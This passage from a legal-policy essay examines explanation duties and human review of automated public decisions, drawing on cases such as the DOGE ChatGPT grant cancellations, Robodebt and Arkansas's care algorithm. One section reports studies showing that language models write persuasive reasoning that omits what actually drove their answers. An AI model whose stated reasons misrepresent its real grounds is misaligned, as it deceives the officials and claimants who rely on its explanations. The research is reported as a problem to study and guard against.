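| (c) | What the officer thinks is missing | Point to the specialist's letter on page 61 |
| (d) | How the officer read the file | Ask someone to read the rest |
| (e) | The score's part in the denial | Argue that other people's records say little about hers |
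| (f) | What would change the result | Decide whether an appeal is worth the trouble |
| (g) | A deadline and a responsible official | Reply to a person who can act |

The second letter explains a wrong decision and would probably get it reversed within weeks. The woman knows that her specialist wrote to the agency, so she can see at once from (c) that something has gone wrong, and from (d) how it went wrong.

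Agencies would resist (d) and (e) most, because these require an official to admit that she didn't read the whole file and that a score made her suspicious. If she left both out, the letter would still connect facts to a result, as *State Farm* requires, but it would not meet *Chenery*'s requirement to give all the grounds she relied on. Some officials would read the whole file to avoid having to write (d), which would also be good.

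A letter like this might take 15 minutes longer to write than the first one. For an agency that refuses 20,000 claims a year, that would add 5,000 hours of work, or about three full-time staff.

### The European right to an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union set a similar standard in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month (C-203/22). An Austrian phone company refused a customer because an automated credit check had found her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had run the check, would not explain it in any detail, citing trade secrets.

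The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't use it to check or contest the result. One acceptable method would be to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome, much as (f) does in the letter above.

The court was also stricter about trade secrets than Colorado is. If a company believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. In Colorado, the business makes the first judgement itself and only has to tell the person that it has withheld something. European companies therefore can't refuse an explanation just by calling their model confidential, although few people will go to court over a phone contract.

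This right comes from the GDPR and covers only fully automated decisions, so an agency could tell the disability claimant that it does not apply because an officer signed her denial. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would help her more. It covers decisions based on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. Even if an officer signed the decision, she can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But she has to ask, so she must first know that the agency used such a system.

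It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules in Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it took effect on the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. But the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk was among those postponed, so an agency can argue that no system yet meets the description in Article 86. It can also argue that a tool already in use falls under the later deadline for public authorities. The agency's reading seems somewhat stronger, because a right that refers to high-risk systems has little effect before the law classifies any system as high-risk. Until a court settles the question, a claimant would be safer relying on national administrative law, which in many EU countries already requires officials to give reasons.

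### When a model writes the reasons

Officials who find letters like Dana Wells's too slow to write can now have a language model write them. Nevada's unemployment agency planned to go further and have a Google AI service draft its rulings on benefit appeals. The model would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then write an analysis and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would sign the ruling if she agreed with it. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, cites reports that the agency expected to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

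At ordinary speed, a person can read about 1,250 words in five minutes. A half-hour hearing produces a transcript of roughly 4,500 words, so the referee would need 18 minutes to read it before looking at the evidence. The plan is less worrying if she conducted the hearing herself and remembers it well. Otherwise, she can check whether the draft is well written and plausible, but can hardly check whether it is true. Agreeing with the draft is also much less work, because a referee who disagrees has to revise it and the agency then investigates the discrepancy.

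An invented fact in the referee's ruling could be hard to remove later, because reviewing courts generally accept her findings of fact on the assumption that she weighed the evidence. Pasquale notes that staff of two US federal judges recently used generative AI to draft court orders that misquoted state law and attributed false quotations to defendants.

His main argument is that, accuracy aside, an official must consider a case herself and can't delegate that duty to a machine, however good its prose is. His best authority is *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case from the 1990s about a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island. A statute required a minister to consider what people had written to him about a site that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred, and he relied on a summary. The Federal Court held that this was not enough. Justice Kiefel wrote that a minister who reads only a summary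 considers "someone else's view" of what people have told him. In *Carrascalao* (2017), the same court held that a minister could not properly have considered two immigration cases, with more than 700 pages of material, in 43 minutes.

American law has a weaker version of this duty. The Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that "the one who decides must hear", though assistants may sift and analyse the evidence. When the case came back in 1941, the Court added that judges should not normally question an official about how he reached his decision. So when an American agency states that its referee considered the case, it usually does not have to prove it.

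Pasquale also argues that a model can't replace a human law clerk, because it only predicts the next word and has no experience of the hardship a refusal may cause. The point about prediction is weak, since a system that predicts text may still detect a contradiction late in a long file that a tired referee would miss. The point about responsibility is stronger, because a claimant can ask a referee why she rejected certain evidence, and a superior can discipline her if she has no answer, but neither can hold a model to account.

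The duty can't extend to every official act. Pasquale himself accepts automated decisions in simple, low-stakes cases such as fishing licences, as long as people can appeal to a human. *Tickner* concerned a statute that required a minister to do the task personally, but most benefits laws let officials rely on staff work. Taken literally, a ban on relying on summaries would stop much of the government's work.

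A reasonable compromise is for the official to write down the result and her main grounds, in two or three sentences, before she sees any draft. The model can then turn her note into a clear letter, in the claimant's language if necessary. Writing the note would take a few minutes per case and leave a dated record of what she thought. The compromise would save much less time than Nevada hoped, because she would still have to read enough of the file to form a view.

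### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model's explanation can be clear and persuasive without describing what produced its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes what produced the answer. They can test faithfulness by adding something to a question that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions the addition.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested two models by giving them worked examples in which the correct option was always labelled (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

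Chen and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint had changed the answer, the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations were usually longer than the faithful ones, so a reader can't assume that a detailed explanation is faithful.

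These experiments used quiz questions to test models that have since been replaced, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a benefits office, but the same problem could arise there. If a drafting model can see the risk score of 82, the score may push it towards a denial even though its draft mentions only the claimant's working hours. That letter would pass *State Farm*, but it would fail *Chenery* in a way that nobody could detect by reading it.

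Human officials' accounts of their reasons are also unreliable, but an agency can run a model on the same file many times, which it can't do with a person. It could take 500 draft denials, change the facts each draft cites so that they favour the claimant, and rerun the files. If a draft relied on a 24-hour working week, for example, the agency would change the figure to ten hours. If the model still recommended denial in 150 cases, something left out of the letter was enough to produce the denial in 30% of the drafts. The agency should also rerun the unaltered files, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. The test would show that officers can't safely sign the drafts as they stand, though it wouldn't identify the hidden ground.

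How much this matters depends on how the officer uses the draft. If she has read the evidence and agrees with the draft for the reasons it gives, those reasons are hers, and what happened inside the model matters less. If she signs whatever the model produces, its output is the real cause of the denial, and the letter may not describe either her reasoning or how the model arrived at that output.

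### Rulings on decisions made with a chatbot

Courts have begun to review official acts that relied on chatbots. The most detailed ruling so far is *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, by a federal judge in New York (McMahon, 2026). The Endowment is the federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and philosophy. In early 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and the Endowment's staff rated its grants accordingly. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, then took over.

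One of them, Justin Fox, went back to the grants that the staff had marked as unrelated to DEI. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a yes or no and an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of the oldest house in Albany, because it celebrated Dutch colonial architecture, and for an edition of ancient Roman laws, because it would help people understand Roman history.

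In April 2025, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The letters said each grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities" and broke the terms of its agreement, but they did not name any term or mention DEI or ChatGPT. They carried the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who had not signed them and did not know anyone had used ChatGPT. He had objected to some cancellations but wrote to Fox that "it's your decision".

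The people who lost their grants learned about the chatbot only because they sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its full record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. In December 2025, McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete. She cited *State Farm* and the rule against post hoc rationalisation, and held that she could not review a decision without the material behind it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the prompt and the answers.

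In May 2026, McMahon ruled the terminations unlawful and permanently blocked the government from enforcing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. She based the ruling on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal authority over the grants. She did not hold that officials may never use a chatbot, or that they must disclose it. The terminations would still have been unlawful with a better model and a careful definition of DEI, because the government would still have been punishing people for their views through officials who had no power over the grants.

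The ruling's clearest lesson about AI is that a government remains responsible for decisions it makes with AI. The government argued that any classification based on viewpoint came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool and written the question, and could not point to one case in which Fox had disagreed with a ChatGPT explanation and spared the grant. McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT may have supplied the reasons its user wanted, which is possible but untested. The ruling is a trial court's decision and does not bind other judges, but governments elsewhere will probably find it hard to blame their software now.

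Honest letters would have exposed the errors much earlier. The foundation restoring the house in Albany could have rebutted the real explanation in a paragraph, but it was given a sentence about priorities, which it had no way to answer. When McDonald was shown some of the explanations, he agreed under oath that they did not justify ending the grants.

The next disputes may be about rules instead of grants. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* connects the case to plans to use language models to remove many federal regulations with very little human oversight. *State Farm* would apply directly, because it was about an agency that dropped a rule without a proper explanation.

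Judges use chatbots too, and their cases give some idea of what courts accept. In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling on an autistic child's medical fees in which the judge had quoted answers from ChatGPT (T-323 of 2024). It found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified his decision before consulting the chatbot. In *Evans v HMRC* (2025), a British tax judge disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise documents in a dispute he was deciding without a hearing. He said he had checked the summaries and had not used the tool for legal research. His disclosure took a few lines, which suggests that the effort of writing one is not a good reason to leave it out.

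### The objection that reasons reward a good story

Caputo is sceptical of relying so heavily on explanations. If courts ask only whether a decision is plausible and documented, agencies gain more from explaining their decisions convincingly than from making good ones. Language models strengthen this objection because they can produce a plausible explanation for either result in seconds. Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that properly audit their AI tools.

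He is right that a convincing letter is weak evidence that a decision was correct, and the experiments on faithfulness support him. But an audit can't replace a letter. If an audit finds that a tool is right about 97% of 100,000 claims, 3,000 people still have the wrong result, and the audit usually can't identify them. Many of them could spot the error if they knew the grounds for the decision, because they know how many hours they worked and which doctors they saw.

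Caputo's objection is a better argument for checking explanations than for dropping them. An agency could pick 200 refusal letters at random each year and have someone from outside the team compare the stated grounds with the file, the tool's output and the officer's notes. At an hour per letter, that would take about five weeks of one person's time. Officers who knew that someone might check their letters would also have less reason to sign a plausible explanation they had not read.

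## Deciding whether human review is real

An agency's records can list an officer as the human reviewer even if she signs letters without reading them. If she is involved before a decision takes effect, the decision may no longer count as "solely automated", which frees the agency from the duties attached to such decisions. Review can also be a remedy after a refusal, when the person affected asks for someone to look at the case again.

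Offering human review after a decision doesn't change how the law classes that decision. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of a bank whose software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. An employee looks at the case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The regulator says this decision lacks meaningful human involvement because nobody considered it before it took effect.

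Colorado treats human review mainly as a remedy. Britain also uses it to determine whether its safeguards for automated decisions apply, which gives agencies a reason to appoint reviewers who do very little.

### Why a nominal reviewer is attractive

Suppose a reviewer clears 400 files in an eight-hour day without a break. She has 72 seconds for each, enough to read about 300 words. In a year of 220 working days she clears 88,000 files. If reviewers spent 20 minutes on each file, the agency would need about 17 of them to do the same work.

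If a British regulator accepted her 72 seconds as meaningful involvement, the agency would save 16 salaries and avoid the British safeguards for solely automated decisions. The people whose files she cleared would then be worse off than if the agency had employed no reviewer, because they would have lost their right under data protection law to have a person look at the case. They might still have an ordinary appeal.

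Misjudging whether human review is real can lead to large penalties. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects an 825 million euro fine on Uber to the EU's rules on automated decisions. European regulators wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review", but in a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations still apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* describes employers who called their recruitment tools decision support, although often nobody was meaningfully involved.

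### What the law counts as meaningful

The Colorado General Assembly wrote the more detailed definition. The table pairs each element of that definition with a review that would probably fail it, using the example of the disability claim with the AI summary and the risk score of 82.

| What Colorado requires of the reviewer | A review that would probably fail |
|---|---|
| Authority to approve, modify or override the decision | She can report a doubtful score, but only another office can change the result |
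| Consideration of relevant, available primary evidence | She reads the AI summary and never opens the medical records |
| Training to conduct the review | She has taken a general course on privacy and nothing else |
| No defaulting to the system's output | She approves every recommendation unless something looks odd |
| Enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations and types of input | She doesn't know that the developer warned against using the score for people with rare illnesses |
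| Enough information to understand the main factors behind the output | She sees only the number 82 |

An agency can show that a reviewer has authority to override the system by producing a document that grants it, but she may not use that authority if her manager treats overrides as mistakes or lost time. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. Colorado's definition doesn't mention penalties.

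The word "available" could cause disputes about evidence. If the specialist's letter is in the agency's archive but not on the reviewer's screen, the agency might argue that it was unavailable to her. A court should reject that argument, because otherwise an agency could narrow the review by designing a poor screen.

The hardest element to establish from a single file is whether the reviewer defaults to the output. A careful reviewer and a careless one will both approve a correct recommendation, and their approvals will look the same in the file. To tell which kind of reviewer signed it, someone has to look at many of that reviewer's decisions or test the reviewer.

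The benefits officer depends on the developer to understand the score. Developers must give the businesses that use their tools a statement of known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for meaningful human review, but they can keep source code and model weights secret. That seems a fair compromise, because knowing that two missed appointments had raised the score would help her far more than having the model weights.

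The definition sets no minimum review time, so a reviewer with 72 seconds could satisfy it on paper. It also doesn't require a new reviewer, so the business could designate the officer who made the original decision. The attorney general must also adopt rules on the review right, and could use them to fix both omissions. The attorney general enforces the law as well, and a person who suspects that her review was a sham can complain but cannot sue the business under this statute.

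The British draft guidance is similar. The reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect it, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. She should be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. She should review every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked ones without meaningful human involvement. The organisation should keep a record of what she did.

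The ICO states that designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement in a particular decision. On that reading, the Arkansas nurse who filled in Ethel Jacobs's assessment was not a human decision-maker, though she was the only person in the process who had met Jacobs. The ICO's example of adequate involvement is a human resources manager who reviews an automated record of late arrivals before deciding to issue a warning. That case is easy because the manager can understand a list of arrival times in a minute and ask the employee about it. A risk score is harder to review because it combines many facts in a way that the manager may be unable to reconstruct.

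This guidance does not yet appear to be final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, and in June the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still described the text as a draft. The ICO plans to withdraw the previous version only when it finishes the new one. The statutory phrase "no meaningful human involvement" already applies, however, so organisations have to apply it with a draft as their most detailed guide. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of British law that covers the police, now uses the same words.

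### How people handle a machine's advice

Both definitions assume that a trained person with authority and evidence will notice bad advice. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, and their results seem to conflict.

The largest of these experiments comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and is reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other facts, and the "fair" ones left both out.

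In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. All the professionals earned more if the person they chose did well.

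The warning made little difference; people followed the discriminatory model about as readily as the fair one. People who worked alone tended to favour women, but those who used the generic model, which strongly preferred men, disadvantaged women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Yet the professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. This is a problem for anyone relying on review as a safeguard, because the professionals' decisions reflected the model's discrimination but little of its accuracy. The task was artificial, however. The professionals had six facts about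 each applicant and no file to investigate, so the experiment is better evidence of how they weighed advice than of whether they could have found an error.

Three experiments in the Netherlands examined public-sector decisions. In the first, participants judged a teacher after receiving a prediction of the teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. They deferred to the algorithm no more than to the expert, so they showed no automation bias. The second experiment had the same result, but participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. In the third, 1,345 civil servants showed neither automation bias nor this ethnic pattern. That experiment took place soon after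 a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so the civil servants may have been unusually alert.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. This selectiveness could help when the software is wrong and the officer is right, but it helps much less when a sound recommendation contradicts an officer's prejudice.

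Advice from language models may be harder to resist because it comes with fluent reasoning. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's help. Half of the doctors received sound advice on every case, and the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for the others. The first group averaged about 85% and the second about 73%. The errors lowered scores even though the doctors had medical training, AI training and a description of each patient, which is close to what the legal definitions require. With so few doctors and only six cases, the size of the effect is uncertain, and it could be larger or smaller in a benefits office than in a clinic.

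Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. The Dutch teacher experiments tested whether people defer to a machine more than to a human expert. People who trusted both too much would show no automation bias on that measure but would still be poor reviewers. The trial with doctors compared good advice with bad advice, which is closer to the question an agency needs to answer. The Joint Research Centre measured how often people followed advice at all. All of these findings could be right. People may ignore much of the advice they get, prefer the advice that suits them, and still absorb some of its errors.

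Explanations did not clearly help. They had no effect on the police officers' trust. In the Joint Research Centre's study, everyone who had a model also saw how each fact had contributed to its grade, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of explanations, but the explanations did not prevent the discrimination. An explanation describes how the model used the facts it had, so a reviewer has to look at the primary evidence to find a letter that the model never received.

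### Green's objection, and the reply

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms (Green 2021). He argues from the experimental evidence that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies assign to them. He also concludes that if a law approves a flawed tool on condition that someone oversees it, and the oversight doesn't work, the law makes the tool look safe. An agency may then adopt software that it would have rejected had it expected the errors to reach the public.

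The arrangement also shifts blame to the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer with 400 files a day works with a tool that is wrong 8% of the time. Her queue contains 32 wrong recommendations a day, and if she catches three in ten, she approves about 22 of them. When one causes a scandal, the agency and the vendor can point out that she signed the decision and had full authority to stop it, even though they chose the tool and the workload. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Green again stressed how many cases overseers have to review on a tight schedule.

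He would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the task at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the tool without approval.

Human review can work in some conditions. Green himself cites evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child welfare hotline used a tool that scored the risk to each child. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had spoken to the caller and could search the county's records, which gave them grounds for doubting a score that a reviewer who sees only a summary and a number would lack. Research by HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies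 the internet and society, also concludes that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous credit lending cases, though a case study of how lenders work can't show how many errors their judgement prevents.

Another reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as with correcting bias. Green's evidence is about detecting errors, so it doesn't refute this reply. But the reply does little to justify nominal review, because a reviewer who spends 72 seconds on a case and never meets the person can't show much empathy.

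Green is more persuasive about review before a decision than about review as a remedy. A person checking a long queue doesn't know which files are wrong or where to look. After a refusal, the claimant can tell the reviewer where to look, for example at the specialist's letter on page 61. Fewer people ask for this review, so the agency can spend half an hour on each request. Public approval of a tool would not help that claimant, because even a tool that deserves approval will get some cases wrong. It would make sense to keep the remedy, and to stop treating a reviewer's presence in the queue as a reason to drop other duties unless the agency can show that the reviewer finds errors.

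### Testing reviewers with known errors

An agency can directly test whether human review is real by placing recommendations it knows to be wrong in the reviewer's ordinary queue. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags.

Suppose the agency adds 50 such files over two weeks to the queue of the reviewer who clears 400 a day. She catches 15 of them, or 30%. The tool's recommendations are wrong 8% of the time, so among 1,000 real files there are 80 errors. If she detects real errors at the same rate, she corrects 24 and leaves 56:

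8% × (1 − 0.30) = 5.6%

Her review has removed fewer than a third of the errors. Because the test used 50 files, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 44%, which would leave between 4.5% and 6.5% of decisions wrong. Even 4.5% is far more than most people would expect on hearing that an official had reviewed every case.

The calculation assumes that she never overturns a correct recommendation. If she wrongly overturned 24 of the 920 correct ones (2.6%), she would create as many errors as she removed. The agency can check for this by having an expert re-examine her overrides, which would number about a hundred or more in the two weeks.

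Agencies often report the override rate instead, because they already have the figure. In this example she overrides 2.4% of recommendations, leaving false alarms aside. Three very different reviewers could produce that number:

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error of a very good tool | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Catches 30% of a weaker tool's errors | 80 | 24 | 56 |
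| Overrides the weaker tool at random | 80 | 24 | About 100 |

A low override rate may therefore mean that the tool is good or that the reviewer is not checking its outputs. A high rate is no better as evidence of effective review, since professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study rejected plenty of advice and did not earn more as a result. The ICO's earlier advice did not rely on the rate alone. According to Data Protection Report, it treated routine agreement as a warning sign only where reviewers also could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed the outputs.

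A reviewer's score depends on which kinds of errors the test files contain. Suppose 20 of the 50 contained an income figure that contradicted a payslip, and the other 30 depended on a document that the AI summary had left out. If she caught 13 of the first kind and only two of the second, her overall score would still be 30%, but she would have found 65% of the wrong figures and about 7% of the omissions. If most of the tool's real errors were omissions, the 30% score would greatly overstate the share she catches. The agency should base the test files on mistakes found through appeals and expert checks, and each file must contain enough evidence for a careful reader to find the error.

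The same method can show whether more time would help. If the reviewer had ten minutes per file and caught 70% of the planted errors, the remaining error rate would fall to 2.4%. The reviewer would spend about 147 more hours per 1,000 files and correct 32 more errors, or about four and a half hours per additional error corrected. That is probably worthwhile for home care but probably not for parking permits. If ten minutes made no difference, the agency would have to look for another cause, perhaps what the screen displays or whether reviewers fear their managers.

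Running the test adds little work for the reviewer, who needs one hour for 50 extra files at 72 seconds each. Preparing the files takes longer, perhaps an hour each for an expert who adapts old cases and changes the names. The agency also has to intercept the test files before the system sends anybody a letter or stops a payment.

Reviewers should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which files are involved. Planting all 50 in one day would make errors unusually common and might alert the reviewer, so the agency should spread them out. It should also not discipline individuals over the results. A reviewer who fears punishment for missed errors can protect herself by overturning anything doubtful, which would raise her detection rate but make her decisions worse. If most reviewers miss the same errors, the workload or the software is more likely to be the cause than the staff.

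No law examined here sets a minimum detection rate, and a single figure would be hard to defend for every kind of decision. But when an agency relies on human reviewers to avoid the "solely automated" rules, regulators could require it to publish the reviewers' detection rate, the kinds of error in the test and the average time spent on each file. An agency that had to report a 30% detection rate and an average of 72 seconds per file would find it difficult to claim that its reviewers were meaningfully involved.

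## Auditing the system and reviewing changes to it

A reviewer who checks files one at a time corrects the errors she notices but not their common cause. If the software applies a wrong rule to everyone, the same error will also be in all the files that nobody asks her to check. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment of supposed welfare overpayments, made an error of this kind for about four years.

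### Why appeals did not stop Robodebt

An Australian's welfare payments depended on her income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. The scheme spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and compared that average with the income she had reported. If the average was higher, the system sent her a notice saying she owed money, and she had to prove that she didn't owe it.

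Suppose a student earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earns nothing and claims a fortnightly benefit of 600 dollars, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income. She reports all this correctly. The software averages her 26,000 dollars over 26 fortnights, which counts her as earning 1,000 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. It then bills her for 13 × 500 = 6,500 dollars that she doesn't owe.

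Carney (2026) reports in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off 1.751 billion Australian dollars, and a settlement in 2025 brought its total bill to 2.4 billion. Carney notes that the departments already held data contradicting the assumption of stable incomes. Checking a few hundred debts calculated from averaged income against payslips would probably have exposed the fault before the launch.

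Some people appealed and won. From 2016, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which can remake officials' decisions, repeatedly questioned the legal basis for averaging, as the minister Bill Shorten said in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. But the department could cancel the debt in each case it lost and carry on with averaging. It "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", according to the Royal Commission findings quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The cases would have become public if the department had appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but it didn't. The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted in testimony covered by The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) that she had never read an important 2017 ruling.

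If 1% of the 526,000 people had appealed and all of them had won, the tribunal would have corrected 5,260 cases and left more than 520,000 unchanged. An agency can spend much less by conceding the few appeals than by fixing the rule. In November 2019, a Federal Court order finally established that no evidence supported such a debt.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended audits, a way to bring significant tribunal cases to senior officials' attention, and publication of first-instance rulings that raise important points of law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* urges every agency to learn from the cases it loses. These measures are cheap, and a lawyer who can find twenty rulings against the same calculation has good evidence of a fault in the system. Carney still thinks Australia has mostly repaired the routes for individual complaints and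 neglected the prevention of systemic harm.

An audit could also have missed the problem by testing the software only against its specification. The software may have divided annual incomes by 26 correctly, and it would then have passed, even though the law required something else. Shorten says this was in the government's initial legal advice. An auditor therefore has to start from the statute and check the code against it.

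### When adopting a tool makes a rule

Robodebt's averaging was in effect a new rule for half a million people. In Arkansas, Legal Aid used rulemaking law to challenge the adoption of a tool. The software that cut Ethel Jacobs's hours also cut Bradley Ledgerwood's care from 56 hours a week to 32. Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy and needs help with every daily activity. He and six others sued in state court, saying they had lost an average of 43% of their hours.

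Chief Justice Kemp (2017) explains in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* that a nurse asked each person 286 questions, the algorithm used the answers to place the person in one of 23 tiers, and the tier determined their hours of care. Nurses could not move anyone to another tier.

State law required the department to give notice of a new rule's substance, or at least its subject. Its notice announced the merger of two care programmes and a pay rise of 31 cents per quarter-hour. The notice did not mention the algorithm, which appeared in the proposed rule and its manual, part of a 242-page packet. A letter told people in the programme, "You will continue to receive the same services". In November 2017, the Supreme Court of Arkansas held that the plaintiffs would probably win and left in place a temporary order in their favour.

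The trial judge later described the algorithm as a departure from past practice with "general applicability and future effect". That description is a workable test for when adopting a tool needs public process. Software that determines results for a whole class of future cases functions as a rule, unlike software that finds documents in a file. An advisory score is harder to classify, but if an experiment showed that officers deny far more claims when they can see the score, the agency could not convincingly call it internal guidance.

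Adopting the Arkansas formula was also a policy choice that no individual hearing could have addressed. By May 2016, the formula had cut hours for 47% of people in the programme and raised them for 43%. Public comment is meant for questions like whether the state should move care from one group of disabled people to another.

A court win on procedural grounds did not get rid of the algorithm. On 14 May 2018, the trial judge barred the department from using it "unless or until it is properly promulgated". Three days later, the department presented the same algorithm to legislators as an emergency rule, which needs no public notice. The judge called the emergency "manufactured" and held the department in contempt.

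In 2019, the state Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding because the order had not expressly ruled out an emergency rule and the legislators had approved this one. Kemp (2019), dissenting in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood*, pointed out that the official who signed the emergency justification knew of no facts to support it. By the time of the ruling, the department had adopted a final rule and the injunction had ended. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*, a legislative panel had backed the department's new rules although Legal Aid's lawyer said the formula had left most recipients with about five hours of care a day, down from eight. A public process lets people object before a tool affects them, but officials can still go ahead after hearing the objections.

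### Rules that a model drafts or repeals

Public comment also depends on someone at the agency knowing why a rule says what it does. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department had already used AI on a still-unpublished aviation rule, according to ScheerPost's *Government by AI* (2026), a reprint of the story. Officials apparently believed AI could do "80% to 90%" of the work, according to Ascher's *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026). The department's top lawyer said he wanted rules that were "good enough", according to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*.

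Faster drafting could be valuable because rulemaking is slow. An agency that uses Gemini must still publish the proposal, answer the important comments and give reasons that meet the *State Farm* standard. But the model's first draft could settle a technical question in a way that nobody at the agency can explain when a commenter asks.

Repeal raises a different problem, because the model may choose which regulations to repeal. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) recounts that in 2025 DOGE proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 provisions into those that a statute requires and those that an agency may drop, and mislabels 3% of them, or 300. The people who rely on those 300 provisions might catch the mistakes if each repeal had its own notice, but probably not if one notice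 covered thousands. Before it proposes any repeals, the agency should put the prompt and the model's labels in the public record and have lawyers check a random sample of the labels.

### Assessing the effects before first use

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a written assessment before an organisation first uses certain high-risk systems. It applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to companies that score people's credit or price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe:

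- how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they may suffer;
- who will oversee it, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

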